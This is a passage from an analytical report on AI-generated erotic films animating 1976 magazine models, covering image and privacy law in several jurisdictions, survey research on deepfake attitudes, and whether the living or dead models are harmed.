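A Danish or Swedish model could still try to rely on a protection of personality that Norwegian judges have developed without a statute. In 2009, the Supreme Court decided that this protection entitled an American snowboarder to compensation for the commercial use of a picture of him. In an earlier case, an appeal court ruled against a photography shop whose radio advertisement had imitated the voice of a well-known film journalist. The judges weighed both sides' interests and found that the shop's were purely commercial.

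The makers of "Sh(AI)ved" could claim an artistic purpose, so their case would be harder to decide than the shop's. But the films use the models' likenesses in sexual scenes, which is more intrusive than imitating a journalist in an advertisement. The research section considers the present scope of this protection unclear.

Norwegian judges would also consider the European Convention on Human Rights, which is part of Norwegian law. In *Reklos and Davourlis v. Greece*, the European Court of Human Rights held that protecting someone's image in principle requires consent when the picture is taken, not only when someone publishes it. The court reasoned that the person would otherwise have no control over later uses. The 1976 models evidently did consent to the photography, so the ruling does not decide their case, but the court's reasoning about later uses supports them.

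### Sweden and Denmark

Cultpix is Swedish, and Sweden has no general right to one's own image like Norway's. A model there would more likely rely on the offence of unlawful breach of privacy, in chapter 4, section 6 c of the Criminal Code, which has been in force since 2018. It covers intruding on someone's private life by spreading certain kinds of material, including images of their sex life or of their wholly or partly naked body, if doing so is liable to cause them serious harm. The penalty is a fine or up to two years in prison, but spreading the material is not an offence if it was justifiable given its purpose and the other circumstances.

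The part about nakedness fits the films better than the part about sex life, because the bodies come from the photographs, while any sex may be invented. Serious harm would be harder to establish. Reprinting a nude picture that a model had sold to a magazine might not be liable to cause it, but a film that makes her seem to have performed a scene is more harmful, especially if her family can recognise her. Cultpix could argue that the historical purpose made the release justifiable, though the argument would be stronger for the original pictures than for invented dialogue.

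Sweden's constitutional protection for free expression covers films on discs and tapes, and an online service can obtain it by applying for a publishing certificate. Where it applies, a court can punish a publication only for offences listed in the constitution, and only under a special procedure. The VHS tape could therefore come under different rules from the streaming version of the same film.

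A model might have a simpler claim over the publicity, because the model would not have to prove nudity or serious harm. A Swedish act of 1978 on names and pictures in advertising forbids businesses to use someone's picture in marketing without that person's consent. Cultpix posted a still from the films on X. If that was marketing and someone in the still is recognisable, Cultpix needed that person's consent.

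Danish law is relevant because the magazine may have been Danish and Cultpix streams worldwide. The Danish government has been preparing a law that fits these films unusually well, since it would protect people from realistic digital imitations of their personal characteristics. A 2025 draft published by the Danish parliament, Folketinget, covers everyone, including foreigners, and sets a starting date of 31 March 2026. IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) reports that Denmark notified the draft to the European Commission, which commented on it in February.

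The law did not take effect on its starting date. In October the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped a new bill could come into force at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Someone had turned a picture of Stampe into a video without her consent, much as Multiformat did with the magazine models. A law that starts in 2027 would not normally apply to a release in May 2026, but it could apply if Cultpix kept streaming the films to Danish subscribers.

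### France

France has the law that most directly covers the films. Article 226-8-1 of the Penal Code, in force since May 2024, makes it an offence to show the public or any third party a sexual montage made with a person's image or words without that person's consent. It also covers sexual pictures or sound generated by an algorithm that reproduce a person's image or words without consent. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a fine of €60,000, rising to three years and €75,000 for publication online.

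A prosecutor would have to prove that the content was sexual, that it reproduced the image of a real person, that someone showed it to others, and that the person had not consented. The article does not require harm and makes no exception for pictures that the person once allowed a magazine to publish. A separate offence covers deepfakes in general but does not apply if the artificial origin is obvious or the publisher states it. The article on sexual deepfakes has no such exception, so the "AI" in the title would not protect the makers.

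Consent is therefore the makers' main defence. They would need evidence that a model had permitted something like the films, and French courts have tended to read permission to use a person's image narrowly. They could also argue that a particular film contained nudity but was not sexual, but that is difficult when the company itself uses the phrase "hanky panky".

Nobody knows what happened at the premiere in Cannes, but this hardly affects the legal question. Even a private screening for one guest could count as showing the film to a third party. If there was no screening, French subscribers could still watch the films, which would give a prosecutor a better connection to France than the premiere.

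### European Union rules

The European Union also requires its member states to make publishing sexual deepfakes a crime. Article 5 of Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, covers making or altering material so that a person appears to engage in sexually explicit activities, and then publishing it online. It applies when the person shown did not consent and the conduct is likely to cause them serious harm. The article also covers publishing real intimate pictures online without consent.

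The directive does not yet help a model directly. Member states have until 14 June 2027 to bring their laws into line with it, and no court can convict Cultpix under a directive alone. Article 5 also allows for freedom of expression and artistic freedom. Sweden will have to make sure that its privacy offence, or a new one, covers invented sexual scenes. The directive does not bind Norway, which is outside the Union, or Denmark, which has opted out of this area of EU law.

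#### The duty to label

The EU's AI Act deals with deception more than consent. Under Article 50, anyone who uses an AI system to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, unless the use is purely personal. If the work is evidently artistic or fictional, they must still disclose this but may do so in a way that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment.

This duty took effect on 2 August 2026, more than two months after the films came out. It would fall mainly on Multiformat, the company that used the AI. Multiformat is Norwegian, but the Act also covers users outside the Union if people inside it receive the results. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving companies with existing AI generators more time to add machine-readable marks to their output, but that duty is separate from the duty to label content for viewers.

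The makers would probably satisfy the lighter rule, since they announced the use of AI and put it in the title.

#### Data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, might be a living model's most practical remedy. It covers information, including pictures, about any identified or identifiable person. Stortingets utredningsseksjon concluded that a deepfake of a real person can be personal data and that the GDPR certainly covers commercial sharing. A company therefore needs a lawful basis for using the picture. The researchers cite a European Parliament study that found only two realistic bases for deepfakes, informed consent and a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's privacy.

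A satirical film about a politician might pass the second test, but it is harder to see why a company's interest in animating an anonymous model should outweigh her interest in not appearing in the film. The Dutch government told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de oproep van experts* (Directoraat-Generaal Rechtspleging en Rechtshandhaving, 2026) that in practice a deepfake made without consent breaches the GDPR, especially if it is sexual.

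The regulation gives extra protection to information about a person's sex life. One exception covers information that the person has clearly made public herself. Cultpix could fairly argue that this exception covers the poses, since they appeared in the magazine. But it can't cover movements or dialogue that someone invented in 2026, because the woman photographed never made those public.

The makers' best defence would be artistic freedom. The GDPR requires national laws to make exceptions for artistic expression where needed, and both Norway and Sweden have them. A regulator would have to decide whether "Sh(AI)ved" qualifies and how far the exception goes. Gramfors's remarks about changing attitudes would help the company, and the planned sale of discs would not by itself rule out the exception, since artists also sell their work.

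A woman who posed for the photographs can complain to a data protection authority without paying for a lawsuit, and can ask the company to erase the material, but she would first have to learn that the films exist. The regulation does not apply to models who have died.

### Pictures that were already public

British and American law both have exceptions for people who have already appeared in intimate pictures, as these models had, but the exceptions work differently.

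In England and Wales, section 66B of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 makes it an offence to share a photograph or film that shows, or appears to show, another person in an intimate state. The offence applies only if the person does not consent and the sharer does not reasonably believe that they do. The Act also covers computer-made images that look like photographs or films, so it can apply to a realistic AI clip.

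Under section 66C, there is no offence if the photograph or film has already been shared publicly and the person shown consented to that earlier sharing. A reasonable belief in both facts is enough. This exception protects someone who reposts a page from the 1976 magazine, if the model consented to its publication. It probably does not protect someone who shares a new film based on that page, because the exception applies to the photograph or film that was shared earlier, and nobody had shared the "Sh(AI)ved" films before 2026.

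Cultpix would then need to show some basis for reasonably believing that the models had consented to the films. The payment the models received for the photographs is a weak basis for that belief.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further by making it an offence in England and Wales to create an intimate image of another adult, or ask someone else to create one, without that person's consent or a reasonable belief that they consent (Bailie, 2026, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly). Multiformat presumably made the films in Norway, so this offence matters less here than the one on sharing. Some countries go further still, including South Korea, where people can be imprisoned for up to three years for buying or watching sexually explicit deepfakes. A subscriber there could therefore be taking a greater risk than the makers took in Norway.

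The American TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Congress passed in 2025, covers a "digital forgery", meaning an intimate image of an identifiable person that someone made or altered by computer and that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. Publishing such an image of an adult online is a federal crime only if all of these conditions are met:

- The person did not consent to the publication.
- The person had not "voluntarily exposed" what the image depicts in a public or commercial setting.
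- What the image depicts is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause psychological, financial or reputational harm.

The second condition is more favourable to Cultpix than the British rule, because it concerns what is depicted rather than a particular photograph. A model who posed nude for a magazine exposed her body in a commercial setting. If an AI clip shows the same nudity and adds only a turn of the head, there is a good argument that nothing in it meets the condition.

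The argument is weaker if the clip adds a sexual act. The model never performed that act, so she cannot have exposed it voluntarily. A defence lawyer might still say that "what is depicted" means her naked body, which she had exposed. The first reading seems better, because the second would leave anyone who had ever posed nude for money with almost no protection against invented sex scenes.

The harm condition also makes a prosecution difficult. A model who discovers the film and is distressed by it has suffered psychological harm, but one who never hears of it probably hasn't been harmed, unless people she knows recognise her and think less of her.

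The Act's rules for websites are easier to use. Platforms that mainly carry material from their users must remove an intimate image published without consent, and have 48 hours after a valid request to do so. These rules have no exception for what the person has already exposed. They took effect on 19 May 2026, the day UNI reported the films, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces them. They cover X, but generally not a streaming service that chooses its own catalogue, as Cultpix does. A model could use them to have an explicit clip removed from X, but not the smiling still if it shows nothing intimate.

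### Three models under these rules

Whether the law forbids such a film depends heavily on the paperwork and on whether the person shown is alive, as three hypothetical models illustrate. Each posed for the magazine as an adult, once lived in Norway, and is recognisable in a film that shows her in an invented sexual scene with dialogue.

The first is alive and signed a release for any purpose, like the one in *Shields v. Gross*. Such a release makes conviction unlikely almost everywhere. Even if a court decided that the wording did not cover new scenes and speech, the makers could argue that they reasonably believed it did, which is a defence in England. In Norway, the release would make gross negligence harder to prove, and the civil claim under section 104 would depend on how the judges read it. The makers would still be at risk in France, because its courts might not accept such general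 wording as consent to a sexual deepfake.

Data protection law is more favourable to her. Under the GDPR, consent has to be specific and informed, and the person can withdraw it at any time. A form signed in 1976 for "any purpose" does not give specific or informed consent to AI films. She could also withdraw whatever consent she did give, and Cultpix would then have to rely on its legitimate interests or on artistic freedom. The 1976 release is the company's best protection against prosecution, but it would be little help against a request from her for erasure.

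The second model is also alive, but no release survives, and she remembers agreeing only to photographs. In a criminal trial, the prosecution would have to prove that she had not consented, and her testimony would be strong evidence of that. In a data protection case, a company that relies on consent has to be able to demonstrate it, so the lack of a release counts against the company. She has a good claim under section 104 in Norway and a strong complaint in France. In Sweden she would still need to show that the film was liable to cause her serious harm, and in the United States that it caused harm or that someone intended it to.

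Even if the release is missing, the makers could argue that they had reason to believe she had consented, because she was paid and the magazine published the photographs. A court would find this more convincing if they had looked for the release and for her.

The third model died in 2015, and no release covers the films. Most of the laws described above protect the living. The GDPR no longer applies to her. In France the right to privacy generally ends at death, though relatives can sometimes claim for an injury of their own. The British and American offences also depend on there being a person who could consent or suffer harm. In Sweden, relatives can sometimes bring a case under a narrow rule on defaming the dead, but they would have to show that the film portrayed her in a degrading way.

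Norway is the exception, because Section 104 protects her until the end of 2030, 15 years after the year of her death. The section does not specify who may consent on her behalf, so a relative's permission might not be enough, although asking for it would clearly be better than asking nobody. Norwegian law on damages also lets close relatives seek compensation for defamation if the person died less than 15 years before the statement. A film released in 2026 falls within that period. The relatives would have to show that an invented sex scene was liable to damage her reputation and that artistic freedom did not justify it.

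A fourth woman who died in 2005 would have lost the protection of section 104 at the end of 2020, even if her face in the film were just as recognisable.

The table gives the likely outcome for each of the three models, assuming the film counts as sexual under the relevant law.

| Law in December 2026 | Alive, broad release | Alive, no surviving release | Died in 2015, no release |
|---|---|---|---|
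| Norway, right to one's own image | Depends on whether the release extends to a film with dialogue | Good claim | Protected until the end of 2030 |
| Norway, sharing intimate material | Conviction unlikely | Possible, but it is uncertain whether AI footage counts as photographic | Doubtful |
| Sweden, breach of privacy | Conviction unlikely | Possible if serious harm was likely | Unlikely, though defamation of the dead might apply |
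| France, sexual deepfakes | Some risk, because a court may read the release narrowly | Strong complaint | Doubtful |
| GDPR | She can withdraw consent, but the makers can plead artistic freedom | Good complaint, subject to the same defence | Does not apply |
| England and Wales, sharing intimate images | Reasonable belief in consent is a good defence | Possible, and the exception for earlier publication probably does not help the makers | Unlikely |
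| United States, TAKE IT DOWN Act | Conviction unlikely | Possible if the invented act is new and harm is proved | Unlikely |

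## Who could be harmed, living or dead

A film can be legal and still hurt the people in it. No reporter has published comments from any of the 1976 models, so the best evidence on how they might react comes from other people whose likenesses were reused in new ways, and from surveys about synthetic sexual images. It is also debatable whether anything done now can harm the models who have died.

### Lena Forsén

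The Swedish model Lena Forsén posed for the November 1972 centrefold of *Playboy*. She turned 75 in March 2026, about the age that a woman who posed for the magazine at 25 in 1976 would be now. In early 1973, Alexander Sawchuk's team at the University of Southern California scanned the picture, according to Digital Camera World's *The patron saint of JPEG has been cancelled* (2024). The scan showed only her face and a bare shoulder. For the next fifty years, engineers used it to test image-processing methods.

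For a long time she seemed happy about this. In 1997 the Society for Imaging Science and Technology gave her a clock dedicated to "The First Lady of the Internet", and in 2019 she told *WIRED* that she was "really proud" of the picture, AOL reported. The documentary "Losing Lena" then urged computer scientists to stop using it. Forsén said she had retired from modelling long ago and that it was "time I retired from tech, too".

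Several publishers banned the picture, including the Optical Society and the roughly 150 Nature journals, according to Gizmodo. The IEEE, a large professional body for engineers, has refused papers that contain the picture since April 2024, and cited Forsén's wishes among its reasons in *New Guidelines for Using the “Lena Image”* (2024). Romanov, in *In Memory of Lenna*, called the rejection "a blow to ourselves" and an example of cancel culture. A reader who agreed with him added that Forsén's preference deserved respect.

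Cultpix can take some encouragement from Forsén's pride in a reuse that nobody could have foreseen in 1972, since a model from 1976 might also enjoy the films. But Forsén later changed her mind, so a model who once approved may not always do so. Outsiders can also misjudge what a model thinks. Gizmodo described Forsén as seeming to hold few strong opinions on the use of her image, although she had asked people to stop using it.

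The engineers also did much less to her picture than Multiformat did to its source photographs. They compressed and sharpened a still of her face, but they did not make her move, talk or take part in a sexual scene. Her tolerance of the test image is therefore only weak evidence that a model would tolerate being animated in a film.

### Performers with AI versions of themselves

Some sex performers welcome AI versions of themselves. The American porn star Jenna Jameson has a "digital twin" on the service OhChat, which fans can talk to by text and voice note. In remarks that the Miami Herald published, she said she agreed only because OhChat leaves performers in control and does not allow "random cloning or deepfake-style replication". She has also set some boundaries for the twin. Riley Reid co-founded Clona.ai, which makes chatbots of real people, including her. In an interview with 404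 Media, she discussed the service, which allows sexual conversations but sets limits meant to keep each chatbot true to the person it imitates.

A 2026 *WIRED* feature described porn stars who use AI clones to stay "forever young". Anderson (2026), in *Cherie DeVille Talks AI Clones and Creator Ownership in WIRED Feature*, writes that one of them, Cherie DeVille, was mainly concerned with ownership, revenue and control. A former magazine model, now 75, might also be delighted to see herself young again, walking about and laughing at 25.

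Actors outside pornography have also used the technology gladly. *The Right of Publicity Can Save Actors from Deepfake Armageddon* (Preminger and Kugler, 2024) describes how Val Kilmer, who had lost his voice to throat cancer, had an AI firm build a copy of it so he could take speaking roles again.

This testimony comes from famous people, and Jameson and Reid were promoting products. It still shows that a person who has worked in pornography will not necessarily object to an AI version of herself. But these performers chose to take part, and Jameson and DeVille stressed control. As far as anyone has reported, the 1976 models had no say over their films and received no share of the income.

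Other performers are in a position closer to the models'. MIT Technology Review reports that people can now re-create porn actors without their consent, and may use the copies to depict sex acts the actors have not agreed to or to scam their fans. A model who posed alone in 1976 may have turned down work with a partner, and an animated film could show her doing what she refused to do.

### How people judge synthetic sexual images

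Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, tested whether a label, such as the "AI" in the films' title, makes a deepfake more acceptable. In their main study, a representative sample of American adults judged deepfake videos made without the consent of the people shown. Participants considered a non-sexual video substantially less wrong when it was labelled as fictional, but labelling a pornographic one made no difference. Most participants wanted criminal penalties for the makers of the pornographic videos.

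In *Violation of my body* (2024), researchers asked 315 people in the United States to imagine deepfakes of themselves. The scenarios differed in who made the deepfake, why they made it and what it showed. Respondents strongly opposed making the deepfakes and opposed sharing them even more, especially if they showed a sexual act. Some were more tolerant of people who only sought them out. According to the research summary in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of sexualised images on X, attitudes also varied by gender, by relationship to the maker and by views on sexual consent. No scenario included consent, so the answers cannot show how much difference an old consent of uncertain scope would make.

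A much larger survey included Denmark, one of the countries the magazine may have come from. In May and June 2023, the polling firm YouGov questioned 16,693 adults in ten countries for a team of researchers. Respondents rated the statement that people shouldn't get upset if someone made a fake porn video of them without permission, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was between 1.4 and 1.8 in every country, and 1.4 in Denmark, so respondents overwhelmingly thought it was reasonable to be upset.

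They also rated whether various acts should be crimes, from −2 (definitely not) to 2 (definitely). Viewing a deepfake scored lowest, 0.68 below distributing one. Women rated viewing about 0.57 higher than men did. Sharing real intimate material scored 0.27 higher than sharing a deepfake, whereas Kugler and Pace's respondents judged the two equally harmful and the deepfake slightly more blameworthy. The results are compatible, because people can consider two acts equally harmful and still want to punish one more.

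None of these studies included a question about someone who had once posed for sexual pictures for money. The nearest comparison in the ten-country survey is between celebrities and ordinary people. The researchers expected more lenient views when the victim was a celebrity, but the difference was only 0.03 for both viewing the deepfake and paying someone to make it, so being a public figure evidently matters little to how people judge deepfake pornography. Having posed nude might matter more, since some respondents blamed the victims in their written comments, and such respondents would probably be harsher on a former model.

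The survey also described deepfake pornography as putting someone's face on a porn actor's body, which is not how Multiformat made its films. A better test would show everyone the same short film, but tell some people that the woman had posed for an erotic magazine and others that the original photograph came from a family album. Varying whether the AI had added movement, speech or sex would show which of these additions people object to.

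#### More recent research

Eaton and colleagues (2025) showed nearly 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia sexual deepfakes that differed only in the victim's gender and race. In all three countries, participants thought the women were harmed more than the men, according to Briefly's *When Deepfakes Harm, Some Victims Are Taken Less Seriously*. The public may therefore worry less about the men in "Sh(AI)ved", whom the coverage has largely ignored. Yet in the ten-country survey, 1.6% of men and 0.7% of women said that someone had made deepfake pornography of them. Both figures are small, but they are a reason not to treat the men as unaffected.

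Le and Döring (2026), in *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, collected 134 Reddit posts about specific cases and closely studied seven of the discussions, including 269 comments. About 86% of the victims were women. People who had discovered a deepfake of someone else, often made by their own partner, started 45.5% of the discussions, more than victims or makers did. Both victims and bystanders described distress and damaged relationships.

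People who write about such a case on Reddit may be unusually upset, so we cannot tell from the posts how common these reactions are. Many of the victims knew the person responsible, and part of their distress came from betrayal. The 1976 models have no such tie to Multiformat. Still, the posts suggest that a model's husband or children might be hurt too.

Le and Döring's definitions are more relevant to the dispute. They write that consensual deepfake pornography requires informed consent from the people it depicts and from the original performers whose material the maker uses. They describe traditional pornography as the work of consenting adults who know about the production, take part voluntarily and are paid. If Cultpix is right about the models, the 1976 magazine meets that description, but the films do not unless somebody told the models about them.

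### How a film could hurt a living model

The most obvious harm is distress. A model might come across the film herself, or hear about it from a sister, an old friend or a former husband who recognised her. She probably cares more about what they think than about what a stranger thinks.

A film can also give people a false idea of what she did. Preminger and Kugler warn that a deepfake can "hijack" a person's record of behaviour. In their example, Taylor Swift could speak out against automatic weapons and still appear in a deepfake selling them. A magazine model may have truthfully told her husband that she only posed for photographs, and a convincing film with sex and dialogue could make him doubt her.

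Many people never learn that such images of them exist. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) reports that almost a quarter of people surveyed in several countries had experienced image-based abuse, and that altered images were the least common form. Its figures may be too low, because victims who do not know about an image cannot report it. The 1976 models may also not know that their photographs were animated.

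A model who finds a clip on social media may struggle to get it taken down. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* cites research from 2026 in which victims found platforms' reporting systems opaque, hostile and often ineffective.

Searching for the models could badly hurt a woman who has never told her family about the magazine, for example if someone else opens a letter sent to her. That risk is a reason to search discreetly, perhaps through an intermediary, and to stop if she does not reply, but it does not justify releasing the film without asking.

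The makers could also have changed the faces. According to The A.V. Club's *AI documentaries won’t let the dead rest* (2026), the documentary "Welcome to Chechnya" (2020) used AI to give gay and lesbian people the faces of American activists, hiding them from a hostile regime. Using volunteers' faces in the same way would have made it much less likely that anyone would recognise a model or that the film would disturb her life. She could still object, because her body would still be in the film.

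### How many of the models have probably died

The Bluesky user's claim was "Statistically at least a few of these models have passed on by now", as Landymore quoted it. This is easy to check roughly. A woman who was 25 in 1976 would be about 75 in 2026. Suppose that each model had a four-in-five chance of living that long, which is about right for a Scandinavian woman of that generation. If the deaths are independent, the chance that all of *n* models are still alive is 0.8 multiplied by itself *n* times. For ten models:

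0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%

The table gives the results for three possible numbers of models.

| Number of models | All still alive | At least one has died | At least three have died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 59% | 3% |
| 10 | 11% | 89% | 32% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | 79% |

With ten models, at least one has very likely died, but "at least a few" is doubtful if it means three or more. Three or more deaths become more likely than not at about fourteen models.

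Men die younger on average, so the male models are less likely to be alive now. If each woman has an 80% chance of being alive and each man has a 70% chance, the chance that the two women and two men in the still Cultpix posted are all alive is 0.8² × 0.7², or about 31%. Models who were already in their thirties in 1976 would be less likely to be alive.

Some of the models are almost certainly alive, by the same arithmetic. With ten models and a one-in-five chance that each has died, the chance that all ten have died is about one in ten million. With only four models, it is about one in 600. The makers therefore could not reasonably have assumed that no models were alive to ask for consent.

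### Whether anyone can wrong the dead

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because once it comes we no longer exist. On that view, if a model died in 2015, the films could not harm that person in 2026. Joan Callahan defended a modern form of this view in *On Harming the Dead* (1987). She thought that people who feel they can harm the dead are really picturing them as they were when alive, and that the good reasons for respecting a will concern the living, such as the heirs.

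If Callahan is right, the films can hurt a dead model's children or widower, but not the model herself. An uncomfortable consequence is that AI erotica would do the least harm when it used people who died without family or friends.

Joel Feinberg reached a different answer in *Harm to Others* (1984) because he understood harm as a setback to a person's interests, meaning the things she has a stake in. This can happen without her noticing. If people in a distant town believe a vicious lie about you, the lie sets back your interest in a good reputation even if you never hear of it. Some interests also outlast the person. If a mother cares how her children will remember her, someone can still damage that interest after she dies.

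Feinberg still had to explain who suffers the harm, since the mother no longer exists. He drew on George Pitcher, who argued in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984) that the victim is the living person she once was. Pitcher thought this did not require the present to change the past. He used Ronald Reagan, then president of the United States, as an example. If the world blew up during the next presidency, Reagan would turn out to have been the second-to-last president all along, but the explosion would not change anything that had already happened in his life. In the same way, a film made in 2026 could make it true that a woman who died in 2015 had hoped for something that was not going to happen.

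The objection is that this puts the harm at a very strange time. The woman would have been worse off in 1990, say, because of something a Norwegian company did 36 years later. A sceptic can reply that if her life went as she wished until the end, nothing strangers did afterwards could make it go worse. But most people care about more than their own experiences. A dying father who learns that someone will cheat his daughter is not comforted by the thought that he won't be alive when it happens.

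On Feinberg's and Pitcher's view, whether the films harm a dead model depends on what she cared about while she was alive. A film that exposes her sets back an interest she really had if she hid the magazine from her family all her life, but perhaps not if she used to bring it out at parties. A general wish not to appear in sex scenes she had never agreed to would be enough, even if she never imagined AI. Multiformat could not have known any of this from the photographs. Her relatives and friends are the people most likely to know, which adds a reason for de Ruiter's advice to ask the next of kin, since they can report her wishes as well as their own.

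The disagreement also applies to living models who never hear of the films, since the films cause them no distress, just as they cause the dead none. Anyone who excuses the films because a living model doesn't know about them must also excuse films of the dead. Someone who thinks the films harm her anyway already accepts much of Feinberg's argument, and only has to be persuaded that the harm can come after her death. The view that deepfakes can wrong people without harming them does not settle the matter, since a sceptic will still ask who suffers the wrong.

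Feinberg's account seems more convincing because it explains why people make promises to the dying and think it matters whether anyone keeps them. But it supports a weaker complaint for dead models than for living ones, who can suffer distress, lose friends or object in person.

### Other projects that animate the dead

In February 2021, the family-history company MyHeritage released Deep Nostalgia, which made the faces in old photographs blink, smile and turn. The movements came from recordings of other people, so they were not the ancestor's own, just as the movements in "Sh(AI)ved" are not the models' own. MyHeritage left out speech to discourage deepfakes of living people, and asked users not to animate a living person without permission.

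The restriction on speech lasted until 2022, when MyHeritage released a separate feature in which ancestors seemed to tell their own life stories. But the typical user was still a relative with a family photograph and some idea of what the dead person would have liked. As far as anyone knows, Multiformat had no connection with the people in its pictures, and it made them speak in erotic films for sale.

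OpenAI's Sora app, released at the end of September 2025, made short videos from written instructions. Living people had to agree before users could put them in a video, but users could depict historical figures freely. Videos of dead celebrities spread quickly. Zelda Williams asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father, the actor Robin Williams, and Bernice King asked people to stop making videos of her father, Martin Luther King Jr. In October, OpenAI blocked videos of him at his estate's request. It also said representatives of other recently dead public figures could ask it to block their likenesses.

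That remedy works for famous people, whose heirs soon hear about the videos and can get the company's attention. It would do little for an anonymous model, whose children might not know that she had ever posed, let alone that she was in a film. The coverage of "Sh(AI)ved" also mentions no way for a relative to ask for a film's removal. If heirs don't know about the films, only a check before release can protect the people in them.

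Ava DuVernay's documentary "14th" uses material closer to that of "Sh(AI)ved", because it animates historical photographs of ordinary people with AI, mostly from Black social clubs and schools. Reviewing it for The A.V. Club in October 2026, Monica Castillo compared the result to the moving photographs in "Harry Potter" and found it ghoulish. She disliked the effect with or without permission, including when Peter Cushing's estate let Disney re-create the actor for a "Star Wars" film. Part of her complaint was about taste, since she also thought the animation looked poorly made and was condescending to the audience. Still, the scenes she describes aren't sexual, so at least one critic finds it disturbing to animate the dead even in harmless scenes.

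Castillo also suggested that DuVernay could have left the photographs still or hired actors to stage the scenes. Multiformat could have restaged the 1976 spreads with adult performers, copying the poses, clothes and rooms, and filmed them moving and speaking. The performers could have read the script first and refused any scene they disliked.
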